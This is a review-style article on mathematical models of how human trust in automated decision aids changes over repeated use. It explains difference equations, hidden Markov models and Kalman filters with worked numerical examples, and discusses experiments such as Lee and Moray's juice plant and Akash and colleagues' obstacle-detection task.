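# Mathematical models of how human trust in automated decision aids changes over time

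## What trust models predict and how they are tested

An automated decision aid advises a person who still makes the decision. One example is software that marks possible threats in drone images. People's trust in an aid changes as they use it repeatedly and see it succeed and fail, and researchers in psychology and engineering have written equations for that change since the early 1990s. For example, if an aid is right in seven cases out of ten and its user learns after each case whether the advice was good, a trust model should then predict how much trust the user would report, whether the user will follow the next recommendation, or both.

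In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) showed 75 people a long series of pictures and then tested their memory in 40 trials. In each trial, participants chose which of two pictures they had seen before, saw an aid's recommendation, chose again, learned whether their final answer was correct and marked their trust on a line that the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The aid's reliability, the share of cases in which it is right, was 70, 80 or 90 per cent. Correct advice raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, depending on how the person had done in that trial. Wrong advice lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0 points. After the last trial, average trust was 56.6 for the 70 per cent aid, 73.8 for the 80 per cent aid and 81.6 for the 90 per cent aid.

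### Trust, reliance and compliance

*Trust in automation*, a review by Lee and See that most later modellers cite, defines trust as a person's attitude that an aid will help achieve their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour, the observable use of the automation instead of doing the task oneself. Compliance is narrower and means agreeing with a recommendation from the aid.

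Some papers define reliance and compliance differently. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of trust measures, defines reliance as passive (the operator leaves the machine alone) and compliance as active (the operator accepts an alert or a recommendation). Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, ran a flight-like multitasking study that measured reliance as how long automation was switched on and compliance as switching it on when prompted. Two papers that report "compliance" may therefore have recorded different acts.

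A person's trust rating may not match their choice to follow advice. Lee and See describe a chain in which beliefs about the aid shape trust, which is an attitude, trust shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Workload, lack of time, the effort of engaging the automation and confidence in one's own ability all affect the later steps. Two people who both rate the 70 per cent aid at 50 out of 100 may therefore have reason to act differently. If one would be right only half the time alone, that person does well to follow every recommendation. If the other would be right nine times in ten, that person does better to ignore the aid when its advice conflicts with their own answer. A person may also distrust a system but have to use it anyway, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Agreement with the aid can be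 coincidence, since the person might have given the same answer without it. Yang and colleagues could separate coincidence from influence because they asked for an answer both before and after the advice.

Findings on how often trust ratings and behaviour differ are mixed. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites work that found a strong relation between them and work that found large gaps, including a study of people answering comprehension questions with a chatbot, which introduced the phrase "trust reliance paradox". Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the reported correlations and found them quite low on average, so people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. The experiment in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* gave one group an aid that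 improved and another group an aid that got worse. Dependence on the aid rose and fell with its reliability, but trust ratings did not. Among the 17 military aviators whom Ranes and colleagues tested, the kind of subtask and the workload predicted use, but neither general willingness to trust automation nor trust rated after each trial did. This result is weak evidence on its own, because the sample is small and a rating at the end of a trial can miss what the person felt in the middle of it. It is consistent with the review of correlations, though, so showing that a model predicts ratings well is not enough to show that it can predict choices.

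### Learned trust and its regularities

*A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) uses Hoff and Bashir's division of trust by its source. Dispositional trust comes from what a person brings to a system before using it, such as personality, culture and general beliefs about machines. Situational trust depends on current conditions, such as task difficulty, bad weather or the operator's mental load. Learned trust comes from experience with the system. The review gives rough time scales of years or decades for dispositional trust, seconds or minutes for situational trust, and hours or days for learned trust.

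Most equations for trust over time describe learned trust. Disposition usually enters only through the starting value, and situational effects are treated as inputs or random noise. The picture-memory experiment by Yang and colleagues gives this simplification some support. People with a greater general propensity to trust automation ended the session with higher trust, but propensity had no significant effect on how much they adjusted their trust from one trial to the next.

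Three regularities recur in studies of repeated use, and modellers often treat them as requirements. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, built their model to satisfy all three, and Yang and colleagues give them names:

- *Continuity*: trust now depends strongly on trust a moment ago.
- *Negativity bias*: a failure usually moves trust more than a success does.
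- *Stabilization*: an average person's trust settles over repeated use of the same aid.

The negativity bias first appeared in experiments where failures were rare, such as Lee and Moray's study of a simulated juice plant, so failures may have affected trust more only because they were unusual. Yang and colleagues made this explanation much less likely. Their 70 per cent reliable aid failed 12 times in 40 trials, and failures still affected trust more than successes did.

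Because trust stabilizes, a model that changes it by fixed steps cannot be right in the long run. Suppose every right answer added 1.5 points and every wrong one subtracted 4.3, which are middling values from the picture-memory data. With an aid that is right nine times in ten, trust that started at 60 would rise about 9 points every ten cases and pass the top of the scale within about fifty cases. With the 70 per cent aid, it would fall by 2 or 3 points every ten cases and never level off. The size of a step therefore has to depend on the current level of trust or on how much experience the person has had with the aid.

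The regularities hold on average but not for every individual. Guo and Yang fitted their model to 39 people who each completed 100 trials of a simulated drone-surveillance task, then grouped them by how well the model matched their trust ratings and how low those ratings were. Most people's trust followed the regularities. A second group, whom they call "oscillators", gave ratings that repeatedly rose and fell throughout the task. A few "disbelievers" reported almost no trust throughout, whatever the drones did.

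Changes in trust depend on more than whether the aid was right or wrong. In the picture-memory task, trust fell by 5.0 points after wrong advice when a person abandoned a correct answer to follow it, but by only 3.7 points when the person kept the correct answer.

### State, input and observation

Trust models that look very different share the same basic structure. The *state* is the person's trust, the *input* is what the aid just did, and the *observation* is what the researcher can record, such as a rating or a choice. One rule gives the next state from the present state and the input, and another connects the state to the observation. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) match these parts between the engineer's standard model of a changing quantity and a model with discrete trust states. The models differ in whether the state is a number or a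 category, and whether the rules are exact or probabilistic.

**Difference equations.** A difference equation gives the next value of a quantity from its present value and the present input. With trust T between 0 and 1, a minimal example (the numbers are only for illustration) is:

after right advice: next T = T + 0.05 × (1 − T)
after wrong advice: next T = T − 0.15 × T

A person whose trust is 0.60 moves to 0.62 after the aid gives a right answer and to 0.51 after a wrong one. The example has continuity, because T appears on both sides of the equation, and at this level a failure changes trust more than a success does. Trust stays within bounds because gains shrink as T nears 1 and losses shrink as it nears 0. If the aid is right 70% of the time, the average gain equals the average loss at about 0.44, and T ends up fluctuating around that level. If the aid is right 90% of the time, the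 level is 0.75.

**The Markov property.** A model has the Markov property if the next state depends only on the present state and input, and not on how the person got there. The two lines above have it:

someone who has sat at 0.60 for a hundred cases drops to 0.51 after an error
someone who has just climbed to 0.60 from 0.30 drops to 0.51 as well

If experience reduces the effect of an error on trust, as Guo and Yang believe, the two people should react differently. Modellers usually handle this by adding information to the state, such as the number of cases seen or a running average of past trust, so that the Markov property holds for the larger state. The property is therefore mainly a requirement that the state include everything relevant from the past, rather than a claim about human memory.

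**Hidden states.** No instrument reads trust directly. Ratings are one sign of it, but a busy operator cannot stop after every alert to give one. Many models therefore treat trust as a hidden state, a condition that the researcher infers from behaviour. A hidden Markov model (HMM) does this with a small number of states, usually high and low trust, and two sets of probabilities. Transition probabilities give the chance of moving between trust states. Emission probabilities give the chance of a behaviour in each state:

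in high trust: agrees with probability 0.9, stays in high trust with probability 0.9
in low trust: agrees with probability 0.3, moves to high trust with probability 0.1

Akash and colleagues observe that a standard HMM doesn't take the machine's actions as input, so the probabilities of moving between trust states are the same after good and bad advice. This makes it a poor model of how someone reacts to an aid. *When To Seek Help* (2024) uses an HMM with inputs, in which these probabilities can depend on events. For example, a person with high trust might keep it with probability 0.95 after right advice and 0.8 after wrong advice.

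The model tracks the probability that the person is in each hidden state, called the belief, and updates it in two steps. Suppose the belief in high trust is 0.70 and the aid errs. If high trust survives an error with probability 0.8, and low trust changes to high trust after an error with probability 0.1, the belief falls to 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59. The second step uses Bayes' rule and the emission probabilities to update the belief from the person's response to the next recommendation. The belief rises to 0.81 if the person agrees and drops to 0.17 if the person refuses. A single response can change the belief this much because the two states in the example produce such different behaviour.

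**POMDPs.** A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a hidden Markov model extended with actions that affect the state and rewards to be maximized. At least some of the inputs are now under the control of the aid or its designer. For example:

action: show the evidence behind a recommendation, which raises the chance of moving from low to high trust from 0.1 to 0.3
reward: minus 3 for the seconds spent reading the evidence, minus 20 for a wrong final decision

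An algorithm can then search for the rule for choosing actions that gives the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. Akash and colleagues used a POMDP this way to choose how much information a simulated reconnaissance robot should display. The designer sets the rewards to reflect the system's goals, not to describe the person. Researchers who compare such a model with human behaviour are therefore testing its transition and emission probabilities, which an HMM with inputs also has.

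### Measures of fit

The measure of success depends on what the model predicts. For trust ratings, the usual measure is the root mean squared error (RMSE), the typical size of the gap between predicted and reported trust. Suppose a model predicts 0.62, 0.60 and 0.58 and the person reports 0.60, 0.64 and 0.50. The gaps are 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08. Squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root gives about 0.053, or roughly 5 points on a 100-point scale. Squaring makes one large miss count for more than several small ones that add up to the same total.

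To test predictions of choices, modellers often use likelihood, the probability that the model assigned to what the person actually did. If the model put the chance of agreement at 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, and the person agreed, agreed and then refused, the likelihood is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.256, compared with 0.125 for guessing by coin toss. Researchers add logarithms instead of multiplying, because the product of hundreds of probabilities is tiny. They also use likelihood to fit models. Akash and colleagues, for example, looked for the transition and emission probabilities that made the recorded choices of 196 people most probable.

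The percentage of choices a model predicts correctly is easier to interpret. The model's prediction is the response to which it assigns the higher probability. The score ignores how high that probability was, and a useless model can score well. If people accept 85 per cent of recommendations, a rule that always predicts acceptance scores 85 per cent without representing trust at all.

A low prediction error for trust ratings can also be misleading. In the picture-memory task, trust changed by only a few points per trial on average, so a rule that repeats the last rating would probably look accurate when predicting the next one. An RMSE means little without the prediction horizon and the RMSE of a trivial rule for comparison.

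A model that closely fits the trust ratings it was fitted to may still predict new ones poorly, because with enough adjustable parameters it can also fit random variation. Guo and Yang guarded against this by leaving out one person at a time. They used the other 38 people to learn which parameter values were common, gave the model the left-out person's first ten ratings and then one rating in every ten trials, and scored its predictions for the trials after the first ten. The average root-mean-square error (RMSE) was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error fell to 0.059 when the model received a rating every second trial and rose to 0.085 when it received one only every 25 trials. Some of the accuracy therefore came from repeatedly asking people for ratings, and less of it came from the equations than the 0.072 figure alone suggests.

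Unseen data can mean later trials from a person whose earlier trials were used to fit the model, data from new people, or data from a new scenario with a different task, stakes, error types, reliability pattern or interface. If a model predicts the behavior of new people in the same experiment, its fitted parameters are not specific to a few participants, but they may still be specific to the task. Akash and colleagues propose applying their model to other decision aids by retraining it on data from the new setting, which would test whether the model's structure generalizes but not whether its probabilities do.

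## Difference-equation models, which treat trust as a continuous level

People's trust ratings usually change by small amounts from one case to the next, so many modellers describe trust as a number that moves a little after each case. The simplest equation of this kind moves trust a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest experience:

next T = T + α × (E − T)

T is trust on a scale from 0 to 1, E is the latest experience (such as 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong), and α sets how quickly trust adjusts to experience. Trust changes in proportion to the gap between experience and present trust, an idea that Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues trace to a model by Jonker and Treur.

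If the coefficient α is 0.2, the latest case contributes 20 per cent of present trust, the case before it 16 per cent and the one before that 12.8 per cent. The effect of a single error halves about every three cases. The equation is stable, which means that a wrong starting value matters less with each case. If two people start with trust levels 0.4 apart and see the same aid do the same things, their levels will be 0.32 apart after one case and about 0.04 apart after ten. Engineers have long used linear equations like this one to describe machines, so they have standard methods for fitting the coefficients, checking stability and correcting predictions with new measurements.

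An equation with few coefficients also needs little data. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, argue that trust can take any value along a continuum, even though a driver either uses the automation or doesn't, and that probabilistic models need far more data to estimate. They fitted separate equations to data from each of 16 people who drove a simulated automated car. The trust equation had three coefficients, which represented the carry-over from the previous time step, the effect of a construction zone and a constant. About eight minutes of driving can be enough to estimate one driver's whole model, which also covers perceived risk and mental workload.

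### Lee and Moray's juice plant

In 1992 John Lee and Neville Moray modelled the trust of people who ran a simulated orange juice pasteurization plant. The simulation used realistic heat-transfer equations and included time lags and feedback loops, so the effects of a mistake could take a while to appear. Participants could run the plant by hand or leave it to automatic controllers. They rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each of 60 trials over three days.

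Lee and Moray began with an ordinary regression that predicted trust from two facts about the same trial: whether a fault occurred, and how efficiently the plant ran, measured as output divided by input. This regression had no memory. A fault in the previous trial had no effect on its prediction, however serious the fault had been. They then added the previous trial:

T(t) = φ1 T(t−1) + A1 P(t) + A1 φ2 P(t−1) + A2 F(t) + A2 φ3 F(t−1) + a(t)

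Here t is the number of the trial, and the terms have these meanings:

- φ1 T(t−1) is the trust that carries over from the previous trial.
- A1 P(t) is the effect of the plant's present performance, and A1 φ2 P(t−1) is the delayed effect of its performance one trial earlier.
- A2 F(t) is the effect of a fault in this trial, and A2 φ3 F(t−1) is the delayed effect of a fault one trial earlier.
- a(t) is random variation.

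Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, report that a carry-over of 0.5 fitted these trust data well. Suppose, for illustration, that a fault lowers trust by 1 point in the trial where it occurs and has no separate delayed effect. Trust is still 0.5 points lower one trial later, 0.25 after two trials and 0.125 after three. If the fault continues, the loss grows from 1 point to 1.5 and then 1.75, and it approaches 2. A lasting fault therefore eventually lowers trust by twice as much as a one-trial fault of the same size. The coefficient φ3 changes the loss in the second trial. If it is 0.4, the loss one trial after a brief fault is 0.9 points, and if it is −0.4, the loss is 0.1.

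The experiments support this kind of gradual memory. In his dissertation on the pasteurization plant, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) found that brief and continuous faults both affected trust over several trials. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that the equation doesn't explain why trust should be a weighted sum of these particular quantities, and that it works only where researchers can supply performance and faults as inputs. The need for these inputs limits the equation's use for decision aids. Software that marks threats in drone images has no direct counterpart to a plant's ratio of output to input, so a modeller would have to redefine performance and refit the coefficients.

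Lee and Moray extended the approach in 1994 to predict how much operators use automatic control. They added self-confidence (SC), the operator's confidence in their own ability to control the plant by hand. Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023), in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, give the equation as:

use(t) = φ1 use(t−1) + A1 [T(t) − SC(t)] + A2 × individual bias + a(t)

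Use is the percentage of automatic control in a trial, and the bias is a constant for each operator. This example sets φ1, which multiplies the previous trial's use, to 0.6 and A1, which multiplies the difference between trust and self-confidence, to 10. It omits the bias and random variation. If an operator who used automation 60 per cent of the time now trusts it 1 point less than they trust themselves, use falls to 26 per cent in the next trial and about 6 per cent in the second. Use therefore changes gradually, as trust does. In the third trial, however, the equation gives an impossible −7 per cent. To prevent this, the linear equation needs limits at 0 and 100, or it can be replaced with a curve that flattens near them.

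In Lee's second experiment, a model of this type explained between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variance in operators' use of the plant's three automatic controllers, not in their trust ratings. These figures don't measure how much trust contributed, because the model also includes the previous trial's use and a constant for each operator, and those two terms might predict use well by themselves if operators rarely change their habits. The constants do seem to reflect real differences between operators. In a third experiment, the same type of model described the use of automation under different faults, and the constants corresponded to operators' general attitudes towards automation.

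Operators also responded differently to failures of automatic and manual control. Lee and Moray (1992) report in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* that operators switched to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible. When disturbances affected manual control, very few switched to automatic, even when staying in manual led to catastrophic failure. A model based on the difference between trust and self-confidence can reproduce this only if self-confidence falls little after manual failures, or if a strong bias towards manual control outweighs the fall.

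### Trust, self-confidence and a threshold for switching

Gao and Lee wanted a model that describes the psychological steps between an event and a decision. They took the order of the steps, from beliefs through attitudes and intentions to behaviour, from a 1975 framework by the psychologists Fishbein and Ajzen. They started from decision field theory, a mathematical theory in which a person's preference between two options builds up over time until it is strong enough for a choice. In their version, an operator forms a belief about how well the automation works, trust gradually follows that belief, and the operator compares trust with self-confidence:

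next belief = belief + (1/b1) × (C − belief)
next T = (1 − s) × T + s × next belief + random variation
preference = T − SC

C is the automation's actual capability. The parameter b1, which describes the interface, is 1 if the operator can see the capability perfectly and larger if the display is less clear. The parameter s sets how quickly trust follows belief. Self-confidence follows the operator's belief about manual control in the same way.

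An operator using automation switches to manual control only when the preference falls below −θ, and switches back only when it rises above +θ. Between those values, the operator stays in the current mode. Two operators with the same trust and self-confidence can therefore be in different modes if their histories differ.

Gao and Lee used b1 = 2, s = 0.5 and θ = 0.27 for an interface that gave useful feedback. Suppose the automation's capability and the operator's trust in it both start at 1, and self-confidence stays at 0.7. A fault then cuts the capability to 0.2. Without random variation, trust falls to 0.80, 0.60, 0.45 and 0.35 over the next four steps. It drops below self-confidence at the second step, but the operator doesn't switch until the fourth, when the difference reaches −0.35. If only b1 changed, to the value of 10 that Gao and Lee used for an interface that played meaningless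 noise, the switch would take 13 steps.

Recovery depends on what the operator can see after switching. Air traffic controllers can observe how well a radar works even when they don't accept its information, but someone who sorts copies by hand can't see whether the photocopier's sorting function has improved. Without new evidence, the operator's modelled belief drifts slowly back towards its initial value. If the automation in the example above recovers fully just after the operator abandons it, an operator who can still observe it returns after seven steps, while one who can't, and whose belief drifts back by one-fiftieth of the remaining gap at each step, returns after about 160. Gao and Lee suggest that this difference may explain why some studies found that people quickly resumed using repaired automation while others found that trust failed to recover fully. Most decision aids are like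 the radar, provided that users later learn whether the advice they rejected was right.

Gao and Lee tested the model against an earlier experiment in which 24 people ran a version of the juice plant for 38 four-minute trials. Some operators heard sounds linked to the state of the plant, and others heard the meaningless noise. Faults affected either automatic or manual control and grew larger as the trials went on. The researchers simulated 100 operators and compared the distribution of time they spent in automatic control per trial with that of the real operators. The model explained 74 to 79 per cent of the variance in the four conditions.

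Gao and Lee chose parameters partly by searching for values that fitted these same data, so the percentages do not show how well the model would predict new operators. They call for tests on a large set of data from different tasks. They also report how the fit changed when they altered one parameter at a time. In the condition with useful sound and manual faults first, the fit was 79 per cent. It fell to 6 per cent when they removed the threshold and to 4 per cent when they made the threshold so high that initial choices became permanent. Removing the lag between belief and trust reduced the fit only to 77 per cent. Assuming that operators saw the automation's capability perfectly raised it to 80 per cent, but Gao and Lee preferred their own value because the plant's display was not perfect. The model's predictions of use therefore depended mainly on the threshold. The data on use gave little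 support to the lag or to imperfect perception, the model's two sources of gradual change, although the researchers did not report a test with both removed.

Trust ratings test gradual change more directly. When the sound was useful and faults affected manual control first, the simulated curves correlated at 0.90 with the average trust of six operators and at 0.86 with their average self-confidence. The correlation for trust was 0.89 with meaningless noise and 0.73 when faults affected automation first. For self-confidence it fell as low as 0.47 in one condition, largely because one operator's self-confidence dropped sharply when the faults began. Correlation measures only whether two curves rise and fall together, so a prediction that was always 0.2 too high could still correlate perfectly.

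The simulated relation between preference and use is a steep S-shaped curve. When trust equals self-confidence, the probability of using automation is about 61 per cent. The probability rises to 88 per cent when trust is 0.3 higher than self-confidence and falls to 25 per cent when it is 0.3 lower. Real operators behaved similarly, usually spending a whole trial in one mode.

Williams and colleagues question whether models should use the difference between trust and self-confidence. They cite a signal-detection study in which participants relied on a system even though they trusted it less than they trusted themselves, and another study suggesting that operators with high trust and high self-confidence tend to prefer more automation. In Gao and Lee's model, someone with trust of 0.9 and self-confidence of 0.8 has the same preference as someone with trust of 0.2 and self-confidence of 0.1.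 The model's threshold can explain the signal-detection finding if trust was only slightly lower than self-confidence, because an operator who was already using automation would continue to use it. It can't explain why people who are high on both would generally prefer more automation than people who are low on both.

### A model with three states

In the models above, trust has one memory, which fades at a single rate once the operator's beliefs are up to date. Akash, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic modeling of trust in human-machine interactions*, added two quantities to the simple equation, one for accumulated experience and one for the expectations that a person brings to the machine:

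T(n+1) = T(n) + αe[E(n) − T(n)] + αc[C(n) − T(n)] + αb[B − T(n)]
C(n+1) = (1 − γ)C(n) + γT(n)

T is trust after n trials and E is the latest experience, as before. C, which the researchers call cumulative trust, is a running average of past trust that gives more weight to recent trials when γ is larger. B is the expectation bias, which stays constant during a session. Each α sets how strongly trust moves towards E, C or B. In this approach, which engineers call "grey-box" modelling, the form of the equations comes from psychological theory and the coefficients are estimated from data.

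Take αe = 0.2, αc = 0.1, αb = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, and start T, C and B at 0.6. After a success (E = 1), only the experience term differs from zero:

T = 0.6 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.680

Cumulative trust stays at 0.6 for now, because it averages in the old value of T. If the aid then fails (E = 0), all three terms pull trust down:

T = 0.680 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.680) + 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.680) + 0.05 × (0.6 − 0.680) = 0.532

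Most of the fall comes from the failure itself. The other two terms lower trust by another 0.012 because trust had risen above the person's past average and expectation. If the failure had come first, trust would have been 0.480 after the failure and 0.602 after the success, ending 0.07 higher than it did with the success first.

If the aid's reliability stays constant, cumulative trust eventually matches current trust and no longer raises or lowers it. With the coefficients above, average trust then settles at 0.8 × reliability + 0.2 × B. If B is 0.6, this gives 0.68 for an aid that is right 70 per cent of the time and 0.84 for one that is right 90 per cent of the time. Trust in a perfect aid settles at only 0.92, because the expectation bias, B, never changes. In the model, someone who starts with low expectations therefore remains somewhat less trusting however long the session lasts,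 which may be reasonable for an hour in a laboratory but is less plausible for a year of daily use.

Cumulative trust affects how long trust takes to settle. Solving the two equations together shows that one part of a disturbance shrinks by about 38 per cent per trial and another by only 6.5 per cent. The model can therefore describe a person who reacts strongly to the last few trials while an older impression fades over dozens, which the simple equation with one coefficient can't do.

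One weakness of the model is that success and failure share the coefficient αe. With all three quantities at 0.6, a success adds 0.08 and a failure subtracts 0.12. At 0.3, a success adds 0.14 and a failure subtracts 0.06. The model thus produces the negativity bias at high trust and the opposite at low trust. At 0.7, roughly the average trust at the end of Yang and colleagues' picture-memory experiment, it would make a failure 2.3 times as powerful as a success, but the ratio in their data was nearer three. Models that switch coefficients between success and failure avoid this restriction. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) presents one such model and reports both symmetric and asymmetric responses among 51 participants.

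### How yes-or-no answers became a trust level

The three-state model's coefficients come from an experiment with 581 online participants. In *A Classification Model for Sensing Human Trust in Machines*, Akash, Hu and colleagues (2018) describe the task, which they also gave to laboratory participants. Participants were told that they were driving a car with a sensor that detects obstacles from images. In each of 100 trials, the sensor reported either an obstacle or a clear road, the participant chose "trust" or "distrust", and the computer showed whether that choice was correct. The sensor was always right in reliable trials and right half the time in faulty trials, a rate that people in pilot studies perceived as pure chance.

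The first 40 trials were long runs of reliable or faulty trials, so that responses had time to settle. Two groups saw the runs in different orders. In the last 60 trials, the sensor switched between reliable and faulty on an irregular schedule. Mixing short and long runs helps separate fast effects on trust from slow ones, which helps in estimating the coefficients of a model that includes both.

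In their 2017 paper, Akash and colleagues calculated a trust level between 0 and 1 for each trial by averaging many participants' answers, since no participant reported such a level directly. If 420 of 500 people choose "trust", the trust level for that trial is 0.84. In both groups, the average was high in reliable trials and low in faulty ones. The paper reports a goodness of fit of about 80 per cent for the general population.

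The 80 per cent figure describes the model's fit to an average, so it doesn't mean that the model predicts 80 per cent of individual answers correctly. The average is much smoother than any one person's answers. Each answer is 0 or 1, while chance variation in the average of a group of 250 people is only about 3 percentage points.

Whether the answers measure trust as an attitude is also debatable. A person who chooses "trust" has accepted that particular report, so the answer is close to compliance. Jeevanandam and Jain classify the averaged quantity in the later version of this model as reliance. The coefficients may still describe how experience changes acceptance of the sensor's reports, but they may differ from coefficients estimated from ratings on a scale.

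### Misses, false alarms and differences between groups

The sensor could miss an obstacle or give a false alarm by reporting one on a clear road. A miss may cause a crash, while a false alarm may cause only unnecessary braking, so a model that scores both as E = 0 leaves out an important difference.

Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Computational Modeling of the Dynamics of Human Trust during Human-Machine Interactions*, combined the first experiment with a second one with 333 participants to study the two errors and include their effects in the model. One simple way to represent a difference between these effects is to give each error its own experience value, E. In the worked example, trust fell from 0.680 to 0.532 after a failure with E = 0. If a false alarm instead counted as E = 0.3, trust would fall only to 0.592.

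The researchers also fitted the model to subgroups. The online participants came from the United States and India, according to *Monitoring Trust in Human-Machine Interactions for Public Sector Applications* (2020), a review of ways to measure trust. Hu and colleagues found that both national culture and gender had significant effects. Participants from the United States showed less trust than those from India and were more affected by misses.

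The two parts of this national difference correspond to different parts of the model. A lower expectation bias reduces trust at every level of reliability. In the worked example, lowering B from 0.6 to 0.4 reduces the settled level by 0.04. A greater sensitivity to misses matters only if the aid makes misses, so two sensors with the same overall reliability but different miss rates could have different effects in the two countries. The experiment doesn't establish that culture is the cause, since online workers in the two countries may also differ in age, income or experience with similar tasks.

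### Whether the models need trust ratings

Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the three-state model is difficult to apply elsewhere because researchers must ask people whether they trust the automation and measure present trust to predict future trust. They conclude that the model can't predict trust from behaviour in real time. If they are right, it is of little use for an aid that advises busy people. Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass argue more generally in *Towards Trust-Aware Human-Automation Interaction* that few practical systems use computational trust models because researchers who build a model to describe a phenomenon often neglect what someone would need to run it.

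The objection applies more to fitting the model than to running it. Once researchers have the coefficients, the equations need only starting values and a record of the aid's successes and failures. The starting values can be rough. In the worked example, if trust and cumulative trust both start 0.2 too high, the error in trust shrinks to about 0.02 after 20 trials, but an error of 0.2 in the expectation bias leaves trust wrong by 0.04 indefinitely. The model can't detect on its own that a particular person is reacting unusually, because nothing the person does enters the equations.

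Lee and Moray's 1994 equation takes trust and self-confidence ratings as inputs, so an operator would have to rate both in every trial before the equation could predict use. Gao and Lee's model calculates trust and self-confidence instead, but it requires values for the actual capability of both the automation and the operator. Gao and Lee acknowledge that capability has no standard definition and is hard to estimate for complex systems.

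Azevedo-Sa and colleagues (2021) estimated drivers' trust in an automated car from their behaviour instead of from ratings. They modelled trust with a linear equation and estimated it with a Kalman filter, a standard engineering method for tracking a quantity that nobody can measure directly. The filter first uses the trust equation to predict the next trust level and calculate how uncertain that prediction is. It then compares the behaviour expected at that trust level with what the driver did, and corrects the prediction by a fraction of the difference. The fraction is larger when the prediction is more uncertain and smaller when the behaviour is a less reliable sign of trust.

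One possible sign is the share of time for which a driver keeps the automation on. Suppose the equation predicts trust of 0.60 with a variance of 0.01, and the driver then uses the automation for 80 per cent of the next few minutes. For simplicity, assume that this share equals trust plus random variation with a variance of 0.03:

fraction = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.03) = 0.25
corrected trust = 0.60 + 0.25 × (0.80 − 0.60) = 0.65

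The variance of the estimate falls to 0.0075, then grows again at the next prediction because trust may change in ways the equation doesn't capture. The driver doesn't have to answer any questions. This is the continuous counterpart of updating the probabilities that someone is in a high-trust or low-trust state, but it produces an estimated trust level and its uncertainty.

A Kalman filter estimates trust accurately only if the assumed link between trust and behaviour is accurate. Patton and Wickens found that this link is weak on average, which suggests that modellers should assume more random variation in behaviour. If its variance is 0.09 instead of 0.03, the same observation raises the estimate only to 0.62. Behaviour can also change for reasons unrelated to trust. In Jeevanandam and Jain's fitted models, perceived risk influenced when some drivers used the automation. A filter that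 attributes all such changes to trust would lower its trust estimate when a driver takes over because the road looks dangerous.

In their 2018 paper, Akash and colleagues tried to detect trust from physical signals instead. They recorded the brain activity (as electrical signals) and skin conductivity of 45 people doing the obstacle task, and trained a program to classify short stretches of these signals as trust or distrust. They labelled every training stretch from a reliable trial as trust and every one from a faulty trial as distrust, regardless of what the person had answered, and justified these labels with the averaged responses of the online participants. The program therefore learned to distinguish periods when the sensor worked from periods when it didn't, which may differ in frustration or mental effort as well as in trust.

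### What averages hide

Averaging over people also hides whether individuals changed their behavior. If 60 of 100 people accept an aid's advice in one trial and 60 accept it in the next, the average is 0.6 both times, whether the same 60 people accepted it twice or 20 stopped accepting it and 20 others started. The three-state model gives the same prediction in both cases because it includes only the average.

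At a trust level of 0.68, the model's best prediction for every participant is that they will accept the advice, which will be wrong for 32 per cent of them. If the same people accept the advice each time, a model that used each person's earlier answers could make far fewer errors.

Jeevanandam and Jain object that Hu and colleagues averaged over people and that Azevedo-Sa and colleagues averaged over time. An average over time does not distinguish a driver who switched the automation off once, halfway through a two-minute period, from one who switched it on and off every ten seconds. The juice-plant data show that averaging over people can also mislead. Operators usually spent a whole trial in one mode, so an average of 50 per cent automatic control could mean that half of them used it all the time and half never did. Gao and Lee avoided this error by comparing the whole distribution of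 use, which also showed that their model needed a threshold.

A smooth average is weak evidence that each person's trust changes smoothly, because people who switch abruptly between two states can produce an average that follows the same kind of difference equation. The average is still enough for a designer who wants to know how many drivers will accept alerts in the week after a fault.

Researchers can fit a difference equation to each person separately. Jeevanandam and Jain did this and counted a driver's model as good if its RMSE was at most 0.1 for trust, perceived risk and workload, and if it correctly predicted whether the automation was on or off in more than 80 per cent of time steps. The models fitted several of the 16 drivers well, but not all of them. The test was easy because they fitted each model to a driver's entire record and scored it on the same data. The automation never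 made an error in their experiment, so the results show how trust responds to difficult roads, not to mistakes by the automation.

Kumar Akash, first author on the 2017 model, later turned to probabilistic models. His dissertation, *Reimagining Human-Machine Interactions Through Trust-Based Feedback*, contains a classical model with continuous states and a probabilistic model of trust and workload.

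## Discrete-state models, which treat trust as high or low

Hidden Markov models and POMDPs usually treat trust as either high or low. They suit decision aids because an aid's log usually contains no trust ratings, only one person's choices to accept or refuse recommendations. A difference equation gives a trust level, so a modeller must add a rule that turns the level into a choice. A two-state model already includes the probability of each choice in each state, so researchers can fit it to the choices alone. These probabilities also allow for chance, since the same person may accept one recommendation and refuse another that looks just like it.

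The aid's actions can change trust too, and their effect may depend on how much the person already trusts it. Akash, Polson and colleagues (2019) found in *Improving Human-Machine Collaboration Through Transparency-based Feedback* that showing people more information tended to raise low trust and reduce high trust. An equation in which information adds a fixed amount to trust can't reproduce this. One that pulls trust towards a middle value can, but the modeller has to choose that form in advance. A two-state model has separate probabilities of changing state for people who start with high trust and people who start with low trust, so fitting it to data can reveal the pattern without the modeller assuming it.

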